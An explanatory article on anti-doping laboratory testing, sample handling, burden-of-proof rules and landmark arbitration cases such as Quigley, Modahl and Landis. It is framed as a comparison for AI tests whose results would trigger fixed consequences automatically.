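# Judgement in anti-doping laboratories under strict-liability rules, and what it shows for automatically binding AI tests

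## How a sample becomes a sanction

Anti-doping laboratories test athletes' urine and blood for drugs and methods that sport prohibits. The central rule of anti-doping is strict liability, under which the presence of a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample is a violation and nobody has to prove intent, fault or knowledge. *The World Anti-Doping Code*, an online guide from the British anti-doping agency UKAD, states that athletes alone are responsible for any such substance in their system, however it got there.

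People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. In an automatically binding AI test, a model's result would trigger a fixed consequence, such as a halt to training or a block on release, without anyone making a further decision. Sport is a useful comparison because it has decades of published disputes about tests with fixed consequences.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code and its technical standards, accredits laboratories, and can appeal against other bodies' decisions. Anti-doping organisations order the tests and prosecute the cases. They include international federations, national agencies and the organisers of events such as the Olympic Games. Only WADA-accredited laboratories may analyse samples for doping control, according to WADA's *An Athlete's Guide to the Significant Changes in the 2021 Code*. The Court of Arbitration for Sport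 (CAS) hears most final appeals. The Code applies to athletes through the rules of anti-doping organisations, which copy its core articles. For example, *Article 2* of the 2027 rules of New Zealand's agency, the Sport Integrity Commission, repeats WADA's wording and commentary on strict liability.

WADA rewrites the World Anti-Doping Code about every six years. The next version, the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new edition of WADA's binding rules for laboratories takes effect the same day, and until then the *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021) applies. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, describes the new Code as a gradual development rather than a radical change. The main steps from sample to sanction stay the same, but some of the bans change.

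### From the athlete to the laboratory

A test begins when an anti-doping organisation selects an athlete. Collection officers, who work for the organisation or for a contractor, notify the athlete and supervise the urine collection. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025), the edition for 2027, sets the minimum volume at 90 millilitres. The athlete divides the urine between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. An officer writes the bottles' code number on a form. The laboratory's copy should leave out the athlete's name, so that the chemists know the sample only by its number.

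The laboratory does its routine testing on the A sample and keeps the second bottle, the B sample, sealed and frozen, so that if the A sample tests positive there is an unopened portion of the same urine to check.

A courier takes the bottles to the laboratory, where staff log the date, the time and the person who received them. This begins the laboratory's part of the chain of custody, the record of who held and handled the sample from collection to result. Staff also check for leaking bottles, broken seals and codes that do not match the form. If a fault casts doubt on the sample's identity or its fitness for analysis, someone has to decide whether to test it at all, and the laboratory normally asks the organisation that ordered the test. If it gets no answer within seven days, it should report the sample as "not analysed", although WADA lets it test the sample anyway at its own discretion,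 for instance if it suspects that someone swapped the urine.

### Screening and confirmation

The laboratory first screens a small portion of the A sample for a long list of substances, mainly by chromatography coupled to mass spectrometry. The urine extract passes through a column that slows some compounds more than others, so they emerge at different times. The mass spectrometer then turns each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Analysts compare the times and masses with those from a reference sample of the drug. For large molecules such as protein hormones, laboratories also use antibodies that bind to the target, or gels that separate proteins in an electric field.

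A suspicious screening result is only presumptive, so the laboratory has to run a confirmation on a fresh portion from the A bottle. The confirmation method must be at least as good as the screen at telling the target from everything else in the urine. Before running it, the laboratory may ask the organisation whether the athlete has a therapeutic use exemption, permission to take a prohibited drug for a medical condition. If the athlete has one and the organisation tells the laboratory not to proceed with the confirmation, the laboratory reports the sample as negative, with a comment, even though the drug may well be in the urine.

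The finding required at confirmation depends on the substance. For many substances, the laboratory only has to identify the substance, in any amount. One example is synthetic erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells.

Other substances can be in the body legitimately, either because the body makes them, as it does human growth hormone, or because the rules allow a medicine up to a certain dose. For these substances, WADA sets a threshold, which is the amount or ratio above which the substance counts as prohibited. It also sets a decision limit, which is the measured value above which the laboratory reports a positive. The decision limit allows for measurement error or natural variation. The laboratory normally measures three portions of the A sample and takes the mean. A result above the decision limit should mean, with at least 95 per cent statistical confidence,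 that the true value exceeds the threshold. For some substances the threshold and the decision limit are the same. Where they differ, a result between them counts as negative, but the laboratory recommends that the organisation consider testing the athlete again.

Another group of substances has no threshold but does have a minimum reporting level, an estimated concentration below which laboratories normally do not report the substance. Glucocorticoids, a family of widely prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs, are an example. The level only determines whether the laboratory reports the substance, and is not a permitted amount. Athletes can dispute the number for growth hormone because there it is part of the offence. For reporting levels, WADA rules out any defence that the true concentration may have been below the level, and it does not allow anyone to challenge its choice of level.

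The laboratory enters its result in WADA's database, normally within 20 days of receiving the sample. Apart from "negative" and "not analysed", it has two labels to choose from:

- An adverse finding (formally, an Adverse Analytical Finding) is a report that the sample contains a prohibited substance or shows the use of a prohibited method, such as a blood transfusion.
- An atypical finding is a report that requires investigation before anyone decides whether it is an adverse finding. Laboratories use it, for example, for certain drugs that farmers in some countries give to livestock. The athlete may have doped or may have eaten the meat, and the urine alone may not tell which.

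### Notice, suspension and the B sample

An adverse finding goes to the anti-doping organisation, usually the one that ordered the test. Its staff check whether the athlete has an exemption, whether a permitted route such as an inhaler explains the result, and whether anyone appears to have departed from the rules on collecting or analysing samples. Then they notify the athlete.

For the more serious substances, the notice brings an immediate provisional suspension, before anyone opens the B sample or holds a hearing. This is the closest the system comes to a consequence that follows automatically from a laboratory report, but there are exceptions. The organisation can choose whether to suspend when the drug is a "specified substance", WADA's term for one that an athlete is more likely to have taken for some reason other than performance, such as a stimulant in a cold medicine. It may also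 lift a mandatory suspension if the athlete produces good evidence that the case will probably end in a finding of no violation or no fault.

The athlete can request or waive analysis of the B sample, and the organisation can order it even if the athlete doesn't ask. The laboratory that tested the A sample normally tests the B sample too, ideally within 30 days of reporting the A result. The athlete may attend the opening with up to two representatives. If nobody comes, an independent witness checks the seal and the code number. For a drug like EPO, the B sample only has to contain some amount of the substance. For growth hormone, the B measurement must also exceed the decision limit, but it need not match the A measurement.

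If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, the result becomes negative and any suspension for presence of the substance ends. The laboratory must then investigate the discrepancy. WADA warns that the A result is not necessarily wrong in such cases, since some substances break down in storage, but the athlete still gets the benefit of the doubt, at least on a charge of presence.

When the finding stands, the organisation charges the athlete with a violation, but both still have decisions to make. The athlete may admit the charge and accept a sanction without a hearing, and the organisation may decide not to pursue the finding, though WADA and others can appeal that decision.

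### The hearing, and what is strict about strict liability

An athlete who contests the charge has a right to a fair hearing before an impartial panel. The organisation must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard is higher than a balance of probability (more likely than not) and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt; WADA compares it to the one that most countries use in cases of professional misconduct. The panel presumes that the laboratory followed the rules, but the athlete can rebut this presumption. On most points that the athlete has to prove, a balance of probability is enough.

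Strict liability applies only to whether the substance was present in the sample. Whether the athlete was at fault and how long the ban should be are separate questions, though discussions of strict liability often confuse the three.

Article 2.1 of the Code makes it each athlete's "personal duty" to keep prohibited substances out of the body. A positive A sample is sufficient proof of a violation if the athlete waives analysis of the B sample or if the B sample confirms the result. The athlete's state of mind is irrelevant. If a rival spikes a runner's drink before a race and the runner then tests positive, the runner has committed a violation and, in an individual sport, automatically loses the result of that race along with any medal and prize money.

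The panel considers fault afterwards, when it decides on the ban. WADA defines fault as a breach of duty or a lack of care appropriate to the situation. The panel may consider the athlete's age and experience, how much risk they should have seen, and what they did about it. It does not take into account lost earnings or that a career is near its end. If the runner proves the sabotage and shows that all due care could not have prevented it, there is no fault and no ban. If the runner's spouse had spiked the drink, the runner would not be cleared of fault, because WADA holds athletes responsible for the people they trust with their food. Contaminated supplements are not a complete excuse either, because athletes have been warned about them. The panel can still shorten the ban in both cases.

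The starting point for the more serious substances is four years. Under the 2027 Code the ban moves from there roughly as follows:

| What the athlete establishes | Ban |
|---|---|
| Nothing that explains the result | 4 years |
| How the substance got in, and that the context had nothing to do with sporting performance | 3 years |
| How the substance got in, and that the violation was not intentional | 2 years, with further reduction possible |
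| A contaminated source, and no significant fault | From a reprimand to 2 years |
| No fault at all | None |

In this scheme, "intentional" covers athletes who knew they were breaking the rules and those who knew there was a significant risk of it and manifestly disregarded that risk. The ban for a specified substance starts at two years and rises to four only if the organisation proves intent.

The same laboratory report can therefore lead to a four-year ban or no ban. The difference depends almost entirely on an explanation the athlete has to supply, often months after unknowingly swallowing something. An innocent athlete who cannot trace the source is in almost the same position as a guilty one. Athletes with reliable scientific evidence that the result does not fit intentional use are an exception, but WADA itself repeats the panels' description of this route as the "narrowest of corridors",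 and it leads to a two-year ban at best. Strict liability formally applies only to the violation, but in practice it also strongly affects the sanction for an athlete who has no explanation.

### Appeal

Appeals in international cases go to CAS. National cases usually go to a national appeal body first, and WADA or the international federation can then take them to CAS. The athlete, the federation and the national agency each have 21 days to appeal. WADA has a further 21 days after everyone else's deadline, so it can challenge a lenient decision that the other parties have accepted. Rival athletes cannot appeal, even if a disqualification would move them up to a medal.

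The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears doping appeals afresh. Its arbitrators don't have to defer to the earlier panel, and the parties may bring new evidence and arguments. The arbitrators' award is final, apart from the limited review that courts give to arbitration.

A decision that an athlete has committed a violation then binds every organisation that has signed the Code, in every sport and without any further step, so a banned cyclist cannot compete in rowing. WADA puts this under the heading "Automatic Binding Effect". Decisions by an anti-doping organisation, an appeal body or CAS have this effect, but a laboratory report on its own does not.

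## Strict liability before a common code, 1980s to 2003

Before 2004 each sport wrote its own anti-doping rules. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) accredited the laboratories and published a list of banned drugs and a charter of recommended procedures, but it was up to each federation to adopt them. The IOC was moving towards strict liability. The athletics federation wrote the principle into its rules, while the shooting federation applied it without writing it down. A dispute in shooting led the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) to explain why sports bodies wanted such a rule and what would have to accompany it.

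### Quigley and the case for a strict rule

In April 1994 an American shooter named Quigley was in second place overnight at a World Cup skeet event in Cairo when he fell ill with a fever, coughing fits and hallucinations. His coach called the hotel doctor at about three in the morning. The doctor looked over a US Olympic card listing banned and permitted drugs and said that the cough syrup he was prescribing was allowed. But it contained ephedrine, a stimulant on the banned side of the card. Quigley won the gold medal, named the syrup on his doping form and tested positive.

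The shooting federation, the Union Internationale de Tir (UIT), said it was convinced that he had not meant to improve his performance, but it took away his medal and suspended him for three months.

In *CAS 94/129 USA Shooting & Q. / Union Internationale de Tir* (1995), the Court of Arbitration for Sport conceded that strict liability is likely to be unfair to someone in Quigley's position. But it argued that getting food poisoning before a final is also unfair, and the race is not postponed for the sick athlete. Excusing accidental doping, it said, would be deliberately unfair to everyone else in the competition. The court also reasoned that if federations had to prove intent, many cheats would escape because intent is so hard to prove, and the litigation might cripple small federations.

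The food poisoning comparison fits the lost medal well but the suspension less well, because athletes are not suspended for being ill. The arguments about proof and cost apply to both and are probably stronger.

The arbitrators said they would be willing in principle to apply strict liability, but they found for Quigley because the UIT's own rules defined doping as using a listed substance "with the aim of attaining an increase in performance", and the UIT had already decided that he had no such aim. In support of strict liability, the UIT cited its consistent practice since 1982, the IOC's example, and a supplement to its rules under which inadvertent use of ephedrine "shall be penalized". The arbitrators replied that the supplement dealt only with penalties once an offence existed, and that they could not invent a strict-liability rule just because they sympathised with one.

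The arbitrators reasoned partly from how rules affect behaviour. An athlete who has read that only intentional doping is punishable may sensibly accept medicine from a stranger at three in the morning. Under a clear strict-liability rule, Quigley might have refused it. A strict rule can make people more careful only if they know about it, which is why "the rule-makers and the rule-appliers must begin by being strict with themselves". Quigley got his medal back but not his costs, because the arbitrators thought that an experienced team should have known about cough syrups. They expected the UIT to fix its rules, after which a shooter in his position would lose.

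Quigley had also attacked the laboratory work. The arbitrators did not need to rule on this, but they explained that testing rules matter more under strict liability because, once intent is irrelevant, almost everything depends on the test. The UIT's rules required little more than that an IOC-accredited laboratory do the testing. The IOC's charter covered what a laboratory must be capable of to win accreditation, not what it must do and document to prove a particular case. Quigley's expert wanted the full set of requirements, with paperwork that might exceed 200 pages per test. The arbitrators feared that this would lead federations to test less. They asked for "crystal clear" procedures, and suggested that a breach serious enough to put the result in doubt should clear even an athlete who had admitted taking the drug.

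Where the rules were clear, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) did apply strict liability, and the results could be severe. *CAS 95/122 National Wheelchair Basketball Association (NWBA) / International Paralympic Committee (IPC)* (1996) concerned a national team disqualified from the Paralympics because one player had tested positive for a painkiller.

### The testosterone ratio

The body does not produce ephedrine, so finding it in urine shows at least that it came from outside. Testosterone is harder to test for because everyone produces it. A laboratory needs some way to tell the body's own hormone from a drug with the same chemical structure.

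In the early 1980s Manfred Donike and his co-workers introduced the T/E ratio, which compares testosterone with epitestosterone, a closely related steroid that the body also makes. Injecting testosterone adds no epitestosterone, so the ratio rises. The ratio is also unaffected by how dilute the urine is. Most people have a ratio of around 1:1. According to *Current Insights into the Steroidal Module of the Athlete Biological Passport*, the group set the limit at 6:1 after measuring 97 sports students and 1,291 samples from athletes, mostly men, and the IOC adopted the method for doping control in 1982.

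A fixed limit was practical because a laboratory with one anonymous sample had no record of what was normal for that athlete, and hormone studies of individuals were too laborious to do routinely. The scientists knew from the beginning that some people would exceed 6:1 naturally, so they also looked at the athlete's earlier or later samples when interpreting a high result.

Clean athletes can exceed the limit on the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone. Some excrete unusually little epitestosterone, and a few have tumours that produce steroids. Alcohol can raise the ratio, especially in women, and so can hormonal contraceptives, which lower epitestosterone.

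Genes also affect the ratio and can hide doping. An enzyme called UGT2B17 attaches a sugar acid to testosterone, which helps the body pass it into the urine. People who inherit no copy of the gene for it excrete very little testosterone and have low ratios. *UGT2B17 Genotype and the Pharmacokinetic Serum Profile of Testosterone during Substitution Therapy* reports that they make up 77 per cent of the Chinese population, 67 per cent of the Korean and 9 per cent of the Swedish. In the trial behind *Doping test results dependent on genotype of uridine diphospho-glucuronosyl transferase 2B17* (2008), 55 healthy men received a single 500-milligram injection of a testosterone drug. Of those without the gene, 40 per cent never reached 4:1 in the following 15 days. Setting the limit at 1:1 for men without the gene caught many more of them, and setting it at 6:1 for the others eliminated the false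 positives among them.

WADA lowered the limit to 4:1 in 2004, and the literature gives two reasons. *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Do Not Influence the Urinary Testosterone/Epitestosterone Glucuronide Ratio* attributes the change to the risk of missing doping in Asian athletes with low ratios. *Current Insights* stresses that laboratories could by then use a lower limit because they had a better test for confirming suspected doping. Manufacturers make testosterone from plant material with slightly less carbon-13, the heavy carbon isotope, than the body's own steroids contain, and isotope ratio mass spectrometry can detect the difference. Scientists proposed this test for doping control in 1994, and laboratories began using it routinely on suspicious samples in the late 1990s.

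Lowering the limit from 6:1 to 4:1 caught very few more cheats. Mareck, Geyer and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and managing elevated testosterone/epitestosterone ratios*, reviewed 63,510 samples that the Cologne laboratory had analysed between 2005 and 2009. Of these, 1,442 had ratios above 4:1, and the isotope test confirmed doping in 80. It confirmed only four of the 978 samples between 4:1 and 6:1, and 76 of the 464 above 6:1, or about one in six. Some of the other athletes may have doped in ways the isotope test missed, but automatic bans for ratios above 6:1 would have punished many athletes with no other evidence against them. Mareck and colleagues recommended going back to 6:1 until laboratories could judge athletes against their own past values, which WADA's steroid passport has allowed since 2014.

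### Diane Modahl

Diane Modahl, a British 800 metres runner and the Commonwealth champion, gave a urine sample at a meeting in Lisbon on 18 June 1994. The Lisbon laboratory found a testosterone-to-epitestosterone ratio of 42:1, seven times the limit, according to The Independent's *Modahl ruling casts doubt on drug tests*. She learned of the result on 24 August in Canada, where she was preparing to defend her title, and the British Athletic Federation (BAF) called her home. The same laboratory tested the B sample on 30 August and got a very similar result. The next day the world federation, the IAAF, announced that it considered her guilty.

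In a statement printed in The Herald, Modahl replied that a laboratory finding did not prove that anyone had administered testosterone. She asked for a retest at another laboratory and for access to the remaining urine. The IAAF's solicitors refused access. In December a five-member BAF committee found the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt, the standard the rules then required, and banned her for four years, the minimum for a first offence.

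Modahl's defence depended on what had happened to the bottles before they reached the laboratory. The Irish Times' *Modahl's case validates system* reports that they spent from Saturday to Monday afternoon in an office, in daytime temperatures of 21 to 24 degrees Celsius. Modahl said the urine had been unrefrigerated for at least 40 hours and that its pH had risen from five to nearly nine, a sign that bacteria had been growing in it. The BAF's experts accepted that the B sample had deteriorated, but pointed out that its result matched that of the A sample. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same change could have happened in both bottles if they sat in the same warm room.

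In December, Modahl lacked evidence that bacteria could raise testosterone in a urine sample. Simon Gaskell, a professor in Manchester, supplied it for her appeal. *Modahl plans to continue fight in court* (Rowbottom, 1995) describes his experiment. Gaskell took urine from two female athletes after exercise, refrigerated half of each sample and kept the other half at 37 degrees for 72 hours. One athlete's warm urine showed only slightly more testosterone. In the other athlete's warm urine, the ratio was 12.5:1, compared with 2.5:1 in the refrigerated half.

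An independent appeal panel heard the case in July 1995. The England and Wales Court of Appeal recounted the panel's reasoning in *Modahl v British Athletic Federation* (2001). The panel found fault with the chain-of-custody evidence and noted that the laboratory had not recorded the pH of the A sample, but it did not think these failings cast real doubt on the result. It also held that the laboratory was properly accredited, that the urine was Modahl's, and that the chemists had done the analyses correctly. It cleared her only because there was "a possibility, which cannot be ignored" that bacteria had produced the testosterone in the degraded sample.

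The experiment did not show that this had happened. Gaskell kept the urine warmer than the Lisbon office, and for longer, but the ratio still reached only 12.5:1. The Irish Times also noted that, of nine athletes' samples from the meeting, only Modahl's seemed to have degraded, although the samples from Gaskell's two athletes had also differed sharply. Under a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, a realistic possibility of degradation was enough to clear Modahl. The Independent's *Modahl decision 'odd'* reported that an IAAF official called the decision "rather odd" and the testing procedures "watertight". The IAAF announced that it would go to arbitration, where it had overturned other athletes' successful appeals, but it gave up in March 1996.

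Later research supports the mechanism. Molaioni, Abate and colleagues (2005), in *Urine stability, steroid profile and T/E ratio*, stored urine at four temperatures and found that steroids changed fast at 37 degrees, more slowly but still markedly at room temperature, and no more in a refrigerator than in a freezer. In the summer of 2004, their Rome laboratory received 27 samples that had T/E ratios above 6:1 and turned out to be degraded. These findings cannot establish what happened in Modahl's bottles, which nobody ever retested. The IAAF planned a further test in June 1995 but cancelled it two days before, citing a lack of cooperation from Lisbon.

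Modahl then sued the BAF for her lost income. She argued, among other things, that the laboratory had moved premises without telling the IOC or the IAAF, so it was no longer accredited and the case should never have begun. The House of Lords rejected this argument in July 1999. According to the Independent's *Athlete was not entitled to damages* (1999), Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the BAF's rules allowed it to suspend an athlete once a committee considered there was evidence of doping, and that the BAF might have had no way of knowing about the move. He called the system "plainly draconian", but said the IAAF had chosen instant suspension because it believed the sport needed it, even if it sometimes caused injustice.

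Modahl also alleged bias. During a row at an athletics meeting in 1990, the doctor who chaired the BAF committee had said something to the effect that all athletes were guilty until proven innocent. The High Court found that he had not brought this view to the hearing, and the England and Wales Court of Appeal dismissed her appeal in October 2001. It held that even if the doctor had appeared biased, the other members had reached the same verdict independently on the evidence they had, and a fair appeal had since corrected the result. Modahl said she had by then spent more than £1 million on her claim, according to The Independent's *Judges throw out £1m Modahl claim*.

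The Irish Times took the case as proof that the system worked. The system did correct itself, but only after eleven months, and only because the athlete's side produced an experiment that none of the testing bodies had done.

### Nandrolone

Nandrolone is a muscle-building steroid that the body breaks down quickly, so laboratories look for a breakdown product called 19-norandrosterone. Scientists originally believed the body never made this compound itself, and laboratories treated any amount as proof of doping. By 1996 their instruments had become sensitive enough to find traces in people who had taken nothing. Researchers had already found that pregnant women produce the compound naturally, and they later confirmed that men do too.

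A subcommittee of the IOC's medical commission responded with guidelines that advised laboratories to report a man's sample only above 2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per millilitre, and a woman's only above 5. No rule made these numbers part of the offence. Experts also disagreed about men whose samples contained between 2 and 5 nanograms per millilitre, a range that became known as the "grey zone".

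Olivier Bernhard, a Swiss triathlete, fell in the grey zone. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 98/222 B. / ITU* (1999) reports 3 nanograms in his A sample. The laboratory confirmed the substance in his B sample but reported no concentration. Independent tests that Bernhard arranged suggested that his body naturally produced between 2 and 3 nanograms. The arbitrators treated the 2-nanogram level as a scientific presumption that an athlete could rebut. They held that in the grey zone a federation had to bring further evidence of doping or rule out other causes. The triathlon federation had done neither, so they cleared Bernhard.

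In the same year, another CAS panel ruled in a case about two long-distance swimmers that the limit was 2 nanograms, with no grey zone. In 2000 the German wrestler Alexander Leipold lost his Olympic gold medal over nandrolone and challenged the same limit. By then the IOC had written it into the Olympic Movement's anti-doping code, so the arbitrators had to apply it as a rule. They also found the science behind it reliable, though they admitted the evidence could have been stronger. An athlete with Bernhard's 3 nanograms would probably have lost under the Leipold ruling.

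Accurate measurement mattered more now that the number had legal force. At a hearing for the British triathlete Spencer Smith, the laboratory's director revealed that a reported 8 nanograms should have been 3. That was still above the limit of 2, but the arbitrators gave Smith the benefit of the doubt and cleared him. The Costa Rican swimmer Claudia Poll, who had 7 nanograms against the women's limit of 5, argued that the laboratory had not stated its margin of error as international measurement standards require. Her panel said that it had to apply swimming's rules, not those standards, and that her result was above the limit on any calculation.

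### What the 2003 Code was meant to fix

The outcome of a case could depend on which federation brought it. Athletics federations had to prove doping beyond reasonable doubt. In a swimmer's testosterone case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport set a standard of proof below the criminal one (*CAS 98/211 B. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)*, 1999). The possibility that cleared Modahl might not have been enough to clear a swimmer.

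WADA, founded in 1999, wrote a single code to replace this patchwork. Sports bodies and governments endorsed it in 2003, and it came into force in 2004. The code defined the offence without reference to intent, which closed the gap that had saved Quigley, and it set comfortable satisfaction as the common standard of proof.

The Code came with a common laboratory standard and technical documents that turned guidelines into binding rules. One of these documents set the nandrolone limit at 2 nanograms for both sexes. Another addressed the problem in Modahl's case by defining a sample as degraded when the testosterone or epitestosterone that has separated from its sugar acid exceeds 5 per cent of the amount still attached. Under the Code, accredited laboratories were presumed to have followed these rules.

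## Errors in the laboratory and the chain of custody, 2003 to 2013

The Code's rule on laboratory errors is less favourable to athletes than the arbitrators in Quigley's case had wanted. Under Article 3.2, an error helps the athlete only if it may have caused the positive result. In 2009, WADA reworded the article so that athletes had to prove more.

### Who has to prove what

Under Article 3.2, an accredited laboratory is presumed to have followed the laboratory standard, so the organisation does not have to prove every step of the analysis. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2009/A/1752 Vadim Devyatovskiy v. International Olympic Committee* (2010) explains that checking test results is too complex to do from scratch in every case, but warns that a presumption can produce unfair results unless athletes can rebut it.

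To rebut the presumption that a laboratory followed WADA's standard, an athlete must prove, on a balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from it. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), the arbitrators applied only that standard and refused to judge the laboratory by stricter rules that the athlete's experts thought it should have followed. If the athlete proves a departure, the anti-doping organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the adverse finding. If the organisation proves this, the finding stands.

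Under the article in the 2003 Code, the burden moved as soon as the athlete proved a departure. The 2009 Code also required the athlete to prove that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the adverse finding before the burden moved.

Suppose the standard requires a laboratory to run drug-free urine through the instrument immediately before each athlete's sample, to show that no drug is left from an earlier one. A runner's A and B samples both test positive, but the laboratory has no record of this check for either. The analysts cannot remember doing it, and nobody can now find out whether the earlier samples contained the drug.

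- Under the 2003 wording, the runner proves that the check is missing, and the organisation must then prove that leftover drug did not cause the result. It has nothing to prove this with, so its case fails.
- Under the 2009 wording, the runner must first show that leftover drug could reasonably have caused the result. If the panel expects some sign that an earlier sample was positive, the runner has none. The burden never moves, and the runner is banned.

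The evidence is the same in both versions. Neither side can find out what happened, so which side loses depends on the wording. A panel could have read "could reasonably" so generously that the difference almost disappeared, but later panels did not.

There is a good argument for each version. Under the 2003 wording, an athlete could make the prosecutor disprove the effect of any error, however trivial. Under the 2009 wording, the athlete has to do the extra work, with less information, because the laboratory holds the records. The laboratory standard that applied to Landis required a laboratory to supply only a prescribed package of documents, and it did not have to hand over its operating procedures.

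### Landaluce and the second analyst

Iñigo Landaluce, a Spanish cyclist, tested positive for testosterone at the 2005 Dauphiné Libéré, a French stage race that he won. The laboratory standard then required a different analyst to handle the B sample whenever the urine was open and accessible. An analyst who has already found a positive may repeat the same mistake or expect the same answer, which makes the B sample a weaker check. At the French national laboratory in Châtenay-Malabry, an analyst who had worked on Landaluce's A sample also worked on his B sample.

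The Court of Arbitration for Sport decided the case, CAS 2006/A/1119, in December 2006. Under the 2003 wording, the world cycling federation, the UCI, had to prove that the overlap had not caused the positive result. Landaluce did not have to show that the analyst had done anything wrong. The UCI failed to prove its case, so Landaluce received no sanction. A year later, an American panel dismissed the case against the sprinter LaTasha Jenkins under the same rule. USADA, the US anti-doping agency, lists it in *Arbitration Decisions* as a decision "to Set Aside Laboratory Results".

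A safeguard like this one is meant to prevent mistakes that leave no trace. Under the 2003 wording, the prosecutor had to prove that no such mistake had occurred, so a breach was very hard to excuse. The lack of a trace would also make a breach very hard for the athlete to rely on under the 2009 wording.

Sports bodies and governments adopted the 2009 wording in November 2007, less than a year after the Landaluce decision. WADA also dropped the different-analyst rule from the laboratory standard, which from 1 January 2009 required only that the same laboratory test both samples. The new burden of proof took effect on the same day, so an athlete in Landaluce's position would have lost both the rule he relied on and the earlier burden of proof that made it effective.

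### Landis

The American cyclist Floyd Landis won the 2006 Tour de France. He had given a urine sample after the seventeenth stage, on 20 July, and five days later the laboratory that had tested Landaluce reported it positive for testosterone. The laboratory had two separate grounds, a testosterone-to-epitestosterone ratio above 4:1 and an isotope test showing that some of the testosterone was synthetic. Three arbitrators heard the case in public over nine days in May 2007. They rejected the first ground and accepted the second (American Arbitration Association, *Arbitration Award*, 2007).

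The ratio failed because of how the laboratory had identified the two hormones. WADA's technical document required it to match three characteristic fragments in the mass spectrometer before naming a compound, but the laboratory had tracked only one. A ratio means little if either compound may have been misidentified or mixed with another substance, and USADA could not prove that the departure was harmless.

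The isotope test was a separate analysis with its own identification step, so it did not fall with the ratio. The laboratory cleaned the urine, split it into three fractions and identified the breakdown products of testosterone in them. It then burned each compound to carbon dioxide and measured the carbon-13. Diet affects everyone's carbon-13, so the laboratory compared each breakdown product with a reference steroid from the same urine that a testosterone drug does not alter. WADA counted a difference of 3 parts per thousand as positive. The French laboratory added 0.8 for measurement error and required 3.8. Landis's results were as follows:

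| Breakdown product | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5-alpha-androstanediol | 6.14 | 6.39 |
| Androsterone | 3.99 | 3.15 |
| Etiocholanolone | 2.58 | 2.02 |
| 5-beta-androstanediol | 2.15 | 2.65 |

Only the first of the four values was clearly over the limit in both samples. Landis argued that some laboratories required two values over the limit, and that all four should rise and fall together. WADA's criteria required only one, and USADA's experts said that people break down testosterone differently, depending partly on the dose and how they take it. The arbitrators on appeal found the science inconclusive, which was not enough to help Landis.

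Another of Landis's objections shows the 2003 wording working as its drafters presumably intended. The laboratory's procedures required a monthly check that the isotope instrument was "linear", meaning that it gave the same value for large and small amounts of a substance. USADA admitted that the laboratory had not followed this schedule. The first panel treated the lapse as a departure and moved the burden of proof to USADA. But the laboratory had checked the instrument on 26 June and 31 July, and had tested the A sample on 23 July and the B sample on 4 August. Each test came within 30 days of a satisfactory check, so the panel found that the lapse had not caused the result. The laboratory later found a record of an August check. Landis's lawyers called it a forgery, but the appeal panel believed the technician who vouched for it and found no departure.

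Landis also made a more serious complaint, that the technicians had too much freedom to adjust the measurements. They marked by hand where each peak on the graph began and ended, and did not record each adjustment. The first panel had the laboratory reprocess its raw electronic files in front of both sides' experts and a neutral expert, Francesco Botrè. The technicians could not reproduce their original figures exactly, but Botrè reported that the difference for 5-alpha-androstanediol exceeded 3 in both samples whichever method they used.

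During the reprocessing, a value for the drug-free control urine rose from 1.6 to 3.45 when the software corrected the background automatically. That was over WADA's limit, though still under the laboratory's. The arbitrators on appeal thought this might show that the automatic method was unsound and the manual one necessary. That is plausible, but it depends on trusting the experts who favoured the manual method. Several of them ran other WADA-accredited laboratories or had received WADA grants, and Landis pointed out that WADA's code of ethics barred laboratory directors from testifying in an athlete's defence. Christiane Ayotte, who headed the Montreal laboratory, replied that she had sometimes advised against pursuing another laboratory's finding, and the arbitrators accepted her as fair-minded.

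WADA's technical document called for "a continuous record of individuals in possession" of the sample. The French laboratory's custody forms showed when a technician had worked on the bottle, but not who had handed it over or when it went back. Two forms conflicted on who had taken the A bottle out of the refrigerator, and one technician admitted that she had confused two colleagues named Martin.

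The Court of Arbitration for Sport held that laboratories had to follow the "concepts" in the technical document, and that witnesses could fill gaps in the paperwork. It added that a breach would not have mattered, because nobody disputed that the urine was Landis's or that the bottle had stayed in the secure part of the laboratory. The gaps could have caused the positive result only if someone in the laboratory had tampered with the sample, which the arbitrators called "fanciful".

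The Court of Arbitration for Sport dismissed Landis's appeal in June 2008 and confirmed the loss of his Tour title and his two-year ban. The arbitrators found some "less than ideal laboratory practices", but no evidence of the fraud and cover-ups that his lawyers had alleged. They also ordered him to pay USADA $100,000 towards its costs.

In May 2010 Landis admitted that he had used banned drugs and blood transfusions for much of his career. He said he had taken growth hormone in 2006 but still denied taking the testosterone for which he had lost his Tour title. The admission made his defence look much worse but did not settle whether the laboratory had been right about that sample.

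### Devyatovskiy and Tsikhan

Two Belarusian hammer throwers, Vadim Devyatovskiy and Ivan Tsikhan, won silver and bronze at the Beijing Olympics in August 2008. The Beijing laboratory reported testosterone ratios of about 8:1 in both men's A samples, and its isotope test pointed to a synthetic source. The IOC took away their medals in December.

The athletes first had to establish which version of Article 3.2 applied. The IOC had copied the 2009 wording into its rules for the Beijing Games, although the 2003 Code remained in force until January 2009. It argued that its own rule was clear without reference to the 2003 Code. But the IOC's rules also provided that the Code in force at the time of the Games governed them. The arbitrators resolved the contradiction against the IOC, which had written the rules, and applied the 2003 wording.

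Experienced arbitrators described the 2009 World Anti-Doping Code as requiring athletes to prove that a departure "had reasonably caused" the finding. The text requires only that it "could" have. If they can confuse the two wordings, athletes may face a stricter test than WADA wrote.

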